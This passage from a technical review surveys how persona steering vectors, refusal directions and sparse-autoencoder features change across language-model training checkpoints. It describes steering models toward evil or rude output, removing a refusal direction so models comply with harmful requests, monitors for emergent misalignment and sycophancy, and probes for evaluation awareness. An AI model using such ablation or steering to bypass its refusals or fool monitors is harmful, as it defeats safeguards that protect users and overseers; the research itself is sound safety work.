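Moskvoretskii and colleagues sampled 17 checkpoints between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens, 11 of them in the first 4% of pretraining. At each checkpoint, they steered the model on 20 neutral prompts and measured the change in the judge's trait score.

The first usable steering vectors appeared at 12.6 billion tokens, within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding them raised the score by 10 points for evil, 12 for sycophantic and 17 for impolite. At 21 billion tokens, the unsteered model continued a prompt about Alex's business competitors by saying that he would make things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them. Humor developed much later, and steering raised its score by only 5 points even at the end of pretraining.

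As controls, the team used random directions and vectors built from the same continuations with shuffled labels, at the same layer and strength. At the five checkpoints tested, the real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of the controls, so the early results are not a side effect of disturbing the model. Differences between checkpoints are less reliable. The sycophantic vector's effect was 42 points at 415 billion tokens, 14 at 3 trillion and 16 at the end. Human raters agreed with the judge on 91% of comparisons, but each comparison paired a continuation scored below 20 with one scored above 70. Their agreement is therefore little evidence that the judge is reliable for differences of a few points.

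The method also dates the representation late, because it needs coherent text that expresses the trait. At 4.2 billion tokens, the model's continuations were incoherent. At 8.4 billion, some were coherent, but none of those expressed the trait, so nothing passed the filter to be averaged. The representation could still have existed at either checkpoint. A researcher could look for it by running a fixed set of texts written by the finished model through the early checkpoints. As with a refitted probe, the result would need a comparison with step 0.

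### Early steering in OLMo and in Pythia

These results seem to conflict with Xun's finding that steering Pythia along a probe's direction had almost no detectable effect. But the two studies used different directions, steering strengths, tasks and measures.

A logistic probe finds the direction that separates two classes most reliably, which may not be the direction in which they differ most. Suppose the class averages differ by (1, 1), and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second. The best separating direction is then proportional to (1, 100). A step of length 1 along it changes the first coordinate by only 0.01, while the same step along the difference of means changes it by 0.71. If later layers depend on the first coordinate, the persona method's direction would steer the model, while the probe's would have little effect.

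Push strength differs even more. Xun's main test used a push of length 1, while a persona vector at c = 0.5 would be a push of length 25 in a model with activations of length 50. This is probably the most important difference, since random pushes of length 1 barely moved the larger Pythia models' answers either, although Xun reports flat effects at every strength tested. Ravulapalli and Chadha's repair experiments also used pushes half as long as the activation. In Pythia 1.4B, pushing toward the correct word began to work somewhere between 2 and 17 billion tokens, a range that includes OLMo 3's first usable persona vectors at 12.6 billion. Three of Xun's eight checkpoints come before 12.6 billion tokens, where OLMo 3 yielded no vectors at all, though token counts are only roughly comparable between models.

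Persona steering also acts at every response token. In *Stories in Space* (2026), a push along a probe's weights faded within a few layers when applied at a single layer, but lasted to the output when applied at a range of layers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues pushed at only one layer, but for up to 64 tokens, and each hostile word the model writes makes the next one more likely. Even without that feedback, a 2% chance of turning hostile at each token would turn 73% of 64-token continuations hostile.

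Finally, a push that raises the scores of Xun's designated answer and its strongest competitor equally leaves the measured margin between them unchanged. The judge, by contrast, gives credit for any response that sounds evil or rude, however it is worded. A researcher could find out which difference matters by testing both kinds of direction at both doses on the same task and checkpoint.

### Old vectors in post-trained models

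Moskvoretskii and colleagues then added the pretraining vectors to OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), after direct preference optimization (DPO) and after the final stage of reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in trait score, in points out of 100. The last three columns refer to the final Instruct model.

| Trait | Earliest vector, at its own checkpoint | Earliest vector | End-of-pretraining vector | Instruct model's own vector |
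|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 9.7 | 0.1 | 11.3 | 19.4 |
| Sycophantic | 12.1 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 20.1 |
| Impolite | 16.9 | 0.8 (not significant) | 9.6 | 20.6 |
| Humorous | 1.2 (not significant) | 0.2 (not significant) | 1.2 | 8.6 |

Vectors from the end of pretraining still clearly steer the finished Instruct model. Among the earliest vectors, only the sycophancy vector has a useful effect. The earliest evil vector's gain of 0.1 points is statistically significant but negligible in practice. Impolite vectors from before about 3 trillion tokens, halfway through pretraining, have no significant effect on the Instruct model.

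The results at the intermediate stages are similar. The end-of-pretraining evil vector added 24 points after SFT and 13 after DPO, while the earliest one added 1 point after SFT and almost nothing after DPO. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that most of the suppression of these traits happens during DPO. They also report that SFT suppresses impoliteness, citing the SFT model's own impolite vector, which added only 2.5 points. But the impolite vector from the end of pretraining added 20 points to the same model, at a different layer and a higher strength. The SFT model could still be made rude, so its own vector may have been weak partly because of the layer, the strength or the difficulty of extracting a good vector from a polite model.

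The team repeated the study on Apertus-8B, whose first available checkpoint comes at 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining. Evil and impolite vectors already steered that checkpoint. On the Apertus Instruct model, the effect of the impolite vector grew from 9 points when taken from the earliest checkpoint to 29 when taken from the last, and the effect of the sycophantic vector grew from 4 points (not significant) to 30. Evil vectors from all checkpoints had little effect on the Instruct model, at most 9 points.

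### The cosine between the earliest and final vectors

In OLMo 3, the earliest vectors have a cosine of about 0.3 with the end-of-pretraining vectors for the same traits, an angle of about 73 degrees. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have an average cosine of zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.3 is about 19 standard deviations above that average, so the early and late vectors are more similar than random vectors would be.

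Activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If nearly all the variation lay in 20 dimensions, the cosine between random vectors would have a standard deviation of about 1/√20, or 0.22, and a cosine of 0.3 would be unremarkable. A fairer baseline would be the cosine between early and late vectors built from shuffled labels.

The traits may also share a general component. The evil and impolite vectors both contrast an unpleasant character with a pleasant one, for example. Suppose that the vector for a trait, scaled to length 1, is

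v = a g + √(1 − a²) s,

where g is a general direction that stays the same throughout training, s is specific to the trait, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. If the early and late versions of s are perpendicular to each other, the cosine between the early and late v is a². A general component with a² = 0.3 would therefore account for the whole cosine, even though nothing specific to evil had survived.

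A researcher could test this by comparing the early evil vector with the late impolite and humorous vectors, or by subtracting the average of the four traits' vectors at each checkpoint before comparing. Moskvoretskii and colleagues mapped all the vectors in two dimensions and found the four traits separated from the start, which counts against a purely general component. However, such a map can't show how much of the 0.3 is general, and evil and impolite moved in parallel on it.

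A cosine of 0.3 can also understate the continuity. At the end of pretraining, the team extracted evil vectors from descriptions, dialogues and short stories. The cosines between these vectors were all below 0.5, yet each vector could steer the model in the other formats, though the effect was not significant in one of the nine combinations. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven kinds of prompt on Llama 2 7B Chat and likewise found distinct directions that worked about equally well. Some of the change between checkpoints may also come from the text, since each checkpoint generates its own continuations. For instance, sadism became more common in OLMo 3's evil continuations early in training. Running the same texts through both checkpoints would remove this difference.

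The transfer results don't closely follow the vectors' cosine similarity to the final ones. If a vector's effect were proportional to that similarity, the earliest vectors would have about 30% of the final vectors' effect. On the Instruct model, they have 1% for evil, 8% for impolite and 66% for sycophantic. Sycophantic was also the only trait that stayed close to its starting point on the map, so it provides the strongest evidence that an early direction lasted.

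### From steering transfer to inheritance

Moskvoretskii and colleagues infer that post-training keeps the persona directions from pretraining instead of overwriting and reconstructing them. The end-of-pretraining vectors support part of this inference, because the post-trained layers still respond to them. But this transfer can't show that the network still computes the trait in the same way.

The copying and person-guessing networks both write to the unit-length "agree" direction w, and their later layers read the score w·h. Adding 2w raises that score by 2 in both networks, even on the dairy farmer's question about milk, where their unsteered scores differ. Steering adds the vector after the layers that training changed, so it has the same effect whichever computation those layers perform.

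If an early steering vector fails at a later checkpoint, the result is equally ambiguous, because the activations may only have rotated. The researcher can realign the vector with a map between the two checkpoints' activations and test it again.

A more informative test would be to remove the old direction from the late model, at every layer and token position, on prompts that bring out the trait without steering. If the trait weakens more than it does when a random direction is removed, the late model relies on the old direction. The published controls cover only vectors added to the checkpoints they came from.

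This test might show little with the earliest persona vectors, because at a cosine of 0.3, removing the old direction leaves √(1 − 0.3²), or 95%, of the late vector's length. It would be better to split the late vector into the part along the old direction and the remainder, then remove each separately. If removing the old part affects the trait more than its small size would suggest, the early direction still has a special role. If only removing the remainder affects the trait, the late model expresses it mainly through directions that the early vector did not contain.

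A successful removal test shows only that the late network uses the old direction. Finding out which computation writes to it requires patching earlier positions, as in the milk example.

### Refusal directions across post-training

Refusal is a useful comparison because models learn much of it during post-training. Researchers usually compute a refusal direction as the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on benign ones, at the position where the answer begins. Removing this direction often makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

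*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) compared successive versions of OLMo 2 1B. The refusal direction had a negligible effect in the base model but worked after SFT, and the directions from later stages stayed close to the final model's. So the direction's role in refusal seems to have formed during SFT and then persisted.

Labunets also offers an explanation for how SFT could produce a single direction. Let r be the first token of a refusal. The gradient of the training loss with respect to the last layer's activation is

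g = −w_r + Wp,

where w_r is the output vector for that token and Wp is the average output vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. Gradient descent moves activations against g and therefore toward w_r. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I'm sorry", all harmful prompts receive a push in a common direction. Labunets measures the variety of openings by stable rank, which here equals 1 divided by the share of the most common first token. It is 1 if all refusals begin alike and 4 if four openings are equally common. In his experiments, models trained on more varied openings were harder to jailbreak by removing one direction. The match between these training updates and the final refusal direction was only partial, so they probably don't explain all of it.

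Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, also found that refusal directions differ between base and post-trained models and transfer poorly between them, while truthfulness directions stay similar and transfer well. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an intermediate case, using probes for whether OLMo represents that it is being tested. The base model's probe direction had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the post-trained ones at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion. Among the SFT, DPO and final reasoning models, the similarity was at least 0.998, so the largest change in direction again came between the base model and SFT. A switch to chat-formatted prompts at that point could explain some of this change, as in Shire and Kim's study of monitors.

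Training can also be designed to give a model new refusal directions. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) find a direction that controls refusal, remove it during training and train the model to refuse without it. They then find the next direction and repeat the process with all the earlier ones removed. The resulting models have several independent directions that control refusal. If the first direction still works at the end of training, a researcher who tests only that one will find that it transfers successfully but miss the mechanisms that training has added.

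### Fixed trait directions as gauges

A fixed direction can be useful even to someone who doesn't know what writes to it. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used seven trait directions to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as giving bad medical advice makes a model behave badly in general. They extracted directions for traits such as harmlessness, honesty and power-seeking once, before fine-tuning. Every 10 training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation h̄ had moved along each direction d:

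Δs = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀)·d,

where k is the checkpoint and 0 is the model before fine-tuning. For each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they used runs on four datasets to learn how the seven readings predict the rate of misaligned answers.

On three new datasets, the monitors missed 1.8% of the 217 checkpoints where more than 6% of answers were misaligned, and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the 251 others. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, they raised an alarm by the time the share of misaligned answers passed 6%. The test was easier than it may appear, because one of the three datasets produced no misalignment and supplied most of the safe checkpoints. In a more closely matched comparison on a further dataset, harmless fine-tuning also shifted the activations a lot, but the pattern across the seven traits still distinguished it from dangerous fine-tuning.

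That pattern matters because the total movement can be misleading. Two Llama runs had moved equally far along the main axis of change, yet one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. The readings also depend on the training method. In the main experiments, which used LoRA, movement along this axis grew as misalignment developed. When the team updated all the weights instead, the movement reached its full size within 10 steps and no longer indicated how far misalignment had progressed. Nghiem and colleagues therefore expect that a monitor may need recalibration when the training method, model or training length changes.

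## Sparse-autoencoder features matched between checkpoints

Probes and steering directions track only traits the researcher has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so it could reveal a feature nobody thought to look for, such as one for the user's occupation in a network that seemed only to copy the user's opinions. To follow such a feature through training, the researcher has to match it between checkpoints, for example by establishing that feature 17 at one checkpoint is the same as feature 4,032 at another.

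### The training objective

For an activation x, an SAE computes a list of feature strengths f and a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is one feature's direction, usually of length 1. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, train the SAE to minimize the average of

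‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|.

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second favors using few features. A TopK SAE drops the second term and instead keeps only the k largest feature strengths for each activation.

Nothing in this objective refers to other checkpoints, or even to the order of the features. Researchers have therefore linked features over time in three ways:

1. They apply one checkpoint's SAE unchanged to the others, as with a frozen probe.
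2. They train a separate SAE at each checkpoint and match the features afterwards.
3. They initialize each SAE from the previous one and treat features with the same index as the same feature.

### One dictionary for every checkpoint

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) trained a TopK sparse autoencoder with 512 features on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applied it to 25 checkpoints, using about 26,000 multiple-choice questions. They had a language model label the features and kept those whose labels reliably predicted when the feature fired.

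Fewer than 3% of the labeled concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, and over 99% were active at the end. But the share fell 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose 55.9 points by step 40,000. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the features were reorganizing or that training had temporarily become less effective. The activations may also have rotated away from the final SAE's directions and back. Sawmya and colleagues describe no alignment between checkpoints, such as McCann's rotation, to correct for this.

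They also set k to 1, so exactly one feature fires on each question, even in an untrained network. Physics and mathematics concepts were active from the first steps, which they attribute to how often numerical and formal language appears in the training text. Those features may instead have fired because they best fit the untrained activations.

To compare model sizes, the researchers did rotate each model's activations to match the 12B model's. The share of active concepts rose from under 5% at 160 million parameters to about 95% at 410 million. However, one of the two measures of alignment quality also began to rise sharply at 410 million, so the smaller models may have seemed to lack concepts partly because the rotation fitted them poorly. In a third comparison, across layers, features from the earliest layers stopped activating in the middle of the network and became active again near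 the end. A change in the features' directions could also explain this gap.

### Matching separately trained dictionaries

The second approach avoids a fixed set of directions by matching features on when they fire:

1. Run the same text through both checkpoints and record each feature's strength at every token.
2. Compute the correlation r between every early feature and every late one.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the largest total correlation, usually with the Hungarian algorithm.
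4. Accept a pair only if r is above a threshold, such as 0.5.
5. Chain the accepted pairs into lineages. An early feature without a partner counts as a death, and a late feature without one counts as a birth.

The third step matters when features compete for the same partner:

| | Late feature C | Late feature D |
|---|---|---|
| Early feature A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Early feature B | 0.85 | 0.30 |

If the researcher pairs the most similar features first, A goes with C, which leaves B with D at a similarity of 0.30, below the threshold. B then counts as a death and D as a birth. Pairing A with D and B with C gives a higher total similarity (1.65 instead of 1.20), and both A and B survive.

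Rotating the activations doesn't change which inputs a feature can fire on, so matching features by when they fire need not mistake a change of coordinates for the loss of a feature. But it can easily miss the replacement of one feature by another that fires on mostly the same inputs. Suppose an early feature fires when the user says milk is good, and a late one fires when the user's background suggests that opinion. If each fires for half of the users and they disagree on a share q of them, their correlation is r = 1 − 2q. At q = 0.02 the correlation is 0.96, and with a threshold of 0.5 the two features still match unless they disagree on more than a quarter of users.

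Chaining matches across checkpoints weakens the criterion further. If feature A correlates with B at 0.5, and B with C at 0.5, the correlation between A and C can be as low as −0.5. A lineage can therefore end in an unrelated feature even though no death was recorded.

### Feature lineages in Pythia

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) used this method on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M with a threshold of 0.5. They trained separate TopK SAEs on four layers at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They counted a feature as alive if it fired on at least 0.5% of 20,000 sample tokens.

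New features appeared most often in the first 1,000 steps. In the 160M model, 43% of the quarter of features with the most varied firing at step 1,000 lasted to the end, compared with 0.6% of the quarter with the least varied firing. Stecher and colleagues define "persistent carriers" as feature lineages present in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 in the smaller model, 37 of which were already present at step 1,000, and 49 in the larger one, 29 of which were already present at that step. They describe the carriers as a scaffold around which later features organize.

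Those survival rates imply hundreds of lasting lineages among the 3,198 features alive at step 1,000, so persistence can't have been the only criterion. An appendix mentions two more. The carrier's firing had to cover that of many other features, and its decoder direction had to sharpen steadily during training.

Stecher and colleagues tested whether the carriers matter by disabling all of them at once across the four layers and measuring the increase in next-token loss, in nats. They did the same for two comparison groups of similar size.

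| Features disabled together | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Non-persistent features that also cover many others | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Features that cover no others, with similar firing rates | −0.01 | 0.24 |

The carriers had the largest effect in both models, but the gap between the first two groups is clear only in the larger model. In the smaller model, the two groups' 95% intervals overlap (0.51 to 1.26 and 0.27 to 0.90). Nearly all of the carriers' effect in the smaller model came from 19 features with doubtful labels. Many of these features fire on encoding errors, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, and HTML separators. Disabling the 19 raised the loss by 0.91, while disabling the other 32 carriers, which had clearer meanings, raised it by 0.001.

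In a second test, Stecher and colleagues replaced each carrier's final decoder direction with its direction from step 1,000. The loss rose by 0.96 in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one, slightly more than when they disabled the carriers. When they replaced the encoder weights instead, the loss rose by 0.58 and 0.44. They conclude that a feature's firing pattern settles early, while its direction takes the rest of training to calibrate.

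A change of coordinates alone would produce the same result, since writing along an outdated direction can do more harm than writing nothing. Rotating the old directions with a Procrustes map before transplanting them would test this. The selection of carriers also favors the conclusion, because the matching rule required features to fire similarly between checkpoints but not to have similar directions. Matching by direction would have favored features whose directions settled early.

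### Deaths in a network that has not changed

Matching relies on the assumption that two SAEs trained on the same activations would find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other SAE. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them in Llama 3 8B, and two with 32,000 each shared 42% in Pythia-160M. When they compared one Pythia SAE with eight others, about 35% of its features had no counterpart in any of them. Some of these unshared features had clear meanings, so another SAE won't necessarily find a feature just because it is easy to interpret.

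Suppose two checkpoints are copies of the same file, as in the faulty Pythia-2.8B release, and a researcher trains a separate SAE on each. If each SAE has 1,000 features and they share 30% of them, 300 features will seem to persist, 700 to disappear and 700 to emerge, even though the network hasn't changed.

How SAE instability affects matching over several checkpoints depends on how it varies among features. Let pᵢ be the probability that feature i reappears in a new SAE trained on the same checkpoint. In an unchanged network, the expected share of lineages that survive n transitions is the average of pᵢⁿ. If every pᵢ is 0.3, about 0.2% survive five transitions, but if 30% of the features always reappear and the rest never do, 30% survive. The second case would look like a stable core of features and many short-lived ones, even though the network had not changed.

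Real SAEs seem closer to the second case. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations. The average probability that a feature reappeared was 0.75, but many reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

To correct for this, the researcher trains two SAEs with different seeds on the same checkpoint and applies the usual matching rule. The share of features that match is the baseline b. Let m be the share that match between two checkpoints, and s the share that really survive. If real survival is independent of whether a new SAE finds the feature, then

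m = s·b, so s = m/b.

With m = 0.24 and b = 0.30, the apparent death rate is 76% but the real one is 20%. If m equals b, the matching gives no evidence that any feature died. The formula is approximate because features that SAEs find reliably may also last longer, and because b can differ between checkpoints. A stricter test uses several SAEs at each checkpoint and counts a feature as dead only if it appears in nearly all the SAEs from the early checkpoint and none from the late one.

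The baseline varies widely with SAE settings, so researchers have to measure it with their own. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* by Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) reports that 64% of features in a Pythia-70m SAE reappeared under both of two other seeds when k was 64, but only 3.4% did when k was 256. Excluding features that reappeared under only one of the two seeds, the share that reappeared rose from 15% after 50 million training tokens to 76% after a billion. Stecher and colleagues trained each SAE on at most 256,000 activations, so their baseline may be low. Their looser matching rule could offset this, as could their decision to track only features that fire often, which SAEs tend to find more reliably.

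They repeated their study with additional seeds, and the number of carriers changed by no more than 12%. But they don't report how many features match between seeds at a single checkpoint, so two runs could each have found about 50 carriers without finding the same ones. Sawmya and colleagues don't report a second seed. Using a single fixed SAE rules out false deaths from mismatched seeds, but another seed might have yielded different concepts that appeared at different times.

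Paulo and Belrose's 42% for Pythia-160M is a rough substitute for the missing baseline, although it comes from another part of the network and a different matching rule. At that rate, between 1.3% and 42% of features would survive the five transitions from step 1,000 to the end even if the network didn't change. The overall survival rate in Stecher and colleagues' 160M model was probably between 11% and 32%, if the rates for the middle two quarters fell between those for the top and bottom quarters. This is within the range for an unchanged network, so the survival rates alone can't establish that training eliminated any features.

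Seed instability could also explain part of the ablation result. A carrier must reappear in at least four separately trained SAEs, so the selection favors features that any SAE would find. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing such features damaged GPT-2's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The carriers' importance may have little to do with their persistence across checkpoints. A fairer comparison would use non-persistent features that reappear across seeds at the final checkpoint.

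The early burst of births is harder to dismiss, although the baseline probably changes most in that interval. Gerasimov and colleagues found that few features reappeared across seeds when GPT-2 had random weights, so few features from an SAE at step 0 would match later features reliably. Dividing births by the number of training steps also exaggerates the slowdown, because the second interval is nine times as long as the first. But the difference in length doesn't explain the whole decline, because in the 160M model the births themselves, weighted by how many tokens they affected, fell about eightfold between these intervals.

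Even when a feature really has no match, the information it represented may remain. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from different seeds span nearly the same subspace, but each SAE divides it along different axes. In an artificial dataset, 80 independent features reappeared almost every time, while 20 features confined to one plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. Comparing subspaces would avoid mistaking a different choice of axes for the loss of a feature.

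Other apparent deaths occur because the SAE describes a layer badly. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of live features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's loss continued to improve. Stecher and colleagues found that the layer had changed, with its activations collapsing into far fewer dimensions. But by the end of training, the SAE described the layer so badly that replacing its activations with their average did less harm than using the SAE's reconstruction. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) also report, in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, that when the average activation is large compared with the variation around it, features that point away from the average may never fire. Subtracting the average before training the SAE prevents this.

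He, Shen and colleagues (2026) consider matching between separate SAEs error-prone because of the differences between seeds, so in *Learning to Read Out* they instead fit one dictionary to all checkpoints together.

### Starting each autoencoder from the previous one

Xu and colleagues' method, SAE-Track, takes the third approach. In the main experiment, on layer 4 of Pythia-410M, they trained the first SAE on the untrained network's activations for 300 million tokens. Each later SAE started from the previous one's weights and needed only 5 to 15 million tokens.

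They justify this by showing that activations change little in one training step. If the learning rate is η, the gradient's length is at most G, and a unit change in the weights changes an activation by at most L, then one step moves the activation by at most about ηLG. But most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the bound on the change between neighboring checkpoints is 1,000 times larger.

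Even the untrained network had features for individual tokens such as "century", while features for broader concepts formed later. Some features changed meaning during training. One fired at first on "firm" in any sense, including a firm mattress, but by the end it fired only when "firm" meant a company.

To measure how a feature forms, Xu and colleagues took the 25 passages that activated it most strongly at the end of training and computed

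M(t) = average similarity among these passages' activations − average similarity among random passages' activations

at each checkpoint t. For concept features, M mostly rose gradually. This result doesn't depend on following the feature through the intermediate SAEs, since only the final SAE selects the passages. However, it selects passages whose activations are similar at the end, which may account for part of the rise. Xu and colleagues also found that many decoder directions kept moving after the features' meanings had settled. Some of this drift could again be a coordinate change.

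Initializing each SAE from the previous checkpoint's SAE reduces false deaths because the training objective has many local minima. SAEs that start from different random weights reach different minima, while one that starts from the previous SAE's weights tends to stay near them. On an unchanged checkpoint, a fully trained SAE's weights would hardly move, and every feature would still have a match. Even a shared random seed may help. Paulo and Belrose suspect that an earlier success in matching features between layers of Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models depended on all the SAEs starting from the same seed.

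The same continuity can hide the loss of a representation. Suppose the network stops representing the user's stated opinion, which feature 17 used to detect. The feature no longer helps with reconstruction, but training continues to adjust its weights, and it may come to detect the user's background instead. If background and opinion nearly always agree in the data, the passages that activate feature 17 most strongly will look the same as before. SAE-Track would then record the replacement of one feature by another as the gradual drift of a single feature. The total drift can be large even if every step is small. For example, nine turns of 10 degrees, each with a cosine of 0.985, can leave a direction perpendicular to where it started.

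Xu and colleagues acknowledge that two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features, but they did not measure the seed baseline. They compared the last SAE in the series with a freshly trained one on loss, reconstruction and sparsity, but did not check whether the two contained the same features. They also ran the series backward from the final checkpoint and got similar curves. This makes it less likely that early features had used up the SAE's capacity, but each SAE in the backward series also inherits its features from the previous one.

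Comparing features with those of a fresh SAE would be especially informative here, because SAEs with the Σ|fᵢ| penalty are more stable than TopK ones. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 tests, less than 1% of features from SAEs with this penalty almost never reappeared under other seeds, compared with about 10% for a TopK SAE with k = 64. If feature 17 were missing from several fresh SAEs at the late checkpoint, its persistence would probably be an artifact of the warm start. If it were present, the researcher would still need to compare its firing at both checkpoints on users such as the dairy farmer who distrusts milk.

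## Crosscoders trained on many checkpoints at once

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for all the checkpoints, so each feature keeps its index throughout training and doesn't need to be matched across checkpoints, as features from separately trained autoencoders do. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 to compare layers and models. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to the checkpoints of a single training run.

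### One activation and a decoder for each checkpoint

Let aᵗ(x) be the activation at checkpoint t for token x. The crosscoder computes

f(x) = σ(Σₜ W_encᵗ aᵗ(x) + b_enc)
âᵗ(x) = W_decᵗ f(x) + b_decᵗ

Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix, but the crosscoder adds the encoders' outputs together before σ sets weak values to zero. The result is a single list of feature strengths, f. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder, and column i of that decoder, dᵢᵗ, is the direction of feature i at checkpoint t. Training minimizes the average of

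Σₜ ‖aᵗ − âᵗ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ‖dᵢᵗ‖)

where Ω increases with the size of a feature's contribution. In the simplest version, the L1 penalty, Ω(u) = u. If the penalty counted only fᵢ, the crosscoder could avoid it by making every fᵢ tiny and every decoder vector long.

Suppose a layer has two coordinates and represents only whether the user has endorsed a claim. Without an endorsement, the activation is (0, 0) at every checkpoint.

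| Checkpoint | Activation when the user endorses | Decoder vector | Length of decoder vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Step 1,000 | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 |
| Step 143,000 | (0, 2) | (0, 1.9) | 1.9 |

The encoder can take half of the first coordinate at step 1,000 plus a quarter of the second at step 143,000, which gives f = 1 for an endorsement and 0 otherwise. If the true signal at a checkpoint has length s and the decoder vector has length c, that checkpoint adds (s − c)² + λc to the loss each time the feature fires. The minimum is at

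c = s − λ/2, or 0 if s is smaller than λ/2.

The table uses λ = 0.2. At step 0 there is no signal to reconstruct, so a decoder norm above zero would increase both the reconstruction error and the penalty. Researchers therefore interpret a norm near zero as the absence of the feature. Here they would conclude that the feature appeared by step 1,000, then roughly doubled in strength and turned by 90 degrees.

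Only the ratios between a feature's norms are meaningful, since doubling f and halving all three decoder vectors would change nothing. For endorsed prompts, f equals 1 even at step 0, where the activations contain no trace of the endorsement, because the later checkpoints determine f.

### Features across Pythia's training

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, with up to 98,304 features for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger. They used 32 checkpoints, including all 20 released before step 10,000. At each checkpoint, the crosscoder reconstructed activations about as well as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone.

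Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the untrained network, dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. The released checkpoints jump from step 512 to 1,000 and then 2,000, so the start of their formation can't be dated more precisely.

The training loss falls steeply before most of these features exist. Ge and colleagues attribute this early drop to the model learning how often each token occurs and which tokens follow which. During this period, the model's predictions come close to the actual frequencies of single tokens and pairs, and the loss approaches the lowest value possible using those frequencies alone.

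In the 6.9B model, features that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which fire when a token recurs and help predict the token that followed it last time, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A language model rated the complexity of 100 features from their strongest activations. The ratings correlated with the time of peak strength at r = 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

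Most of the features that emerged in the 160M model were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum, because a feature that appears at step 1,000 and lasts to the end is present at 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%. However, short-lived features are probably underrepresented, because the objective favors lasting ones. A feature present at 20 checkpoints can reduce 20 of the 32 error terms, while one present at two can reduce only two, and each takes up one place in the dictionary.

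The features' directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular. After that they turned more slowly, and the final directions still resembled those from just after the shift. Ge and colleagues describe step 1,000 as a universal turning point, but they measured emergent features, whose decoder norms were close to zero before that step. The direction of a vector with almost no length is largely arbitrary, so the near-right angle may show only that these features did not exist yet. The slower turning afterwards is better evidence of movement, and it fits McCann's finding that rotating late Pythia activations repaired most of an old SAE's failure.

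Ge and colleagues also tested whether the decoder norm is a good measure of presence. They trained linear probes on each checkpoint's activations to predict whether a feature fires. The probes' error and the decoder norm had an average correlation of −0.87, so a small norm usually went with a feature that was hard to decode. This test used their smallest dictionary, with 6,144 features.

### From features to grammatical agreement

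To connect features with behavior, Ge and colleagues used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where a phrase separates the subject from its verb. Let m be the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one, and let x̃ be the same prompt with singular and plural swapped. The score of feature i at a checkpoint is

[fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x̃)] · ∂m/∂fᵢ

The first factor is how much the feature's strength depends on the number of the subject, and the second is how much that strength affects the answer. (They averaged the gradient over ten points between the two prompts, since the network isn't linear.)

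In Pythia-160M, features for plural nouns became important first. Features that recognize the phrase after the subject followed, and three of these each had the largest score at different points in training. Two of the three detect where such a phrase ends, one more accurately than the other. This looks like features being replaced within a working mechanism, and possibly like a small rebuild of the mechanism itself.

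Removing a few dozen top-ranked features disrupted performance on agreement, induction and identifying which person receives an object. Keeping only a few dozen restored performance in the agreement tests. On the third task, the top features alone could not restore performance, so the crosscoder had found features that the model needed but not everything it used. All of these results concern a single layer, so they show which features the rest of the network responds to but not how earlier layers computed them.

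### Causal effects at three checkpoints

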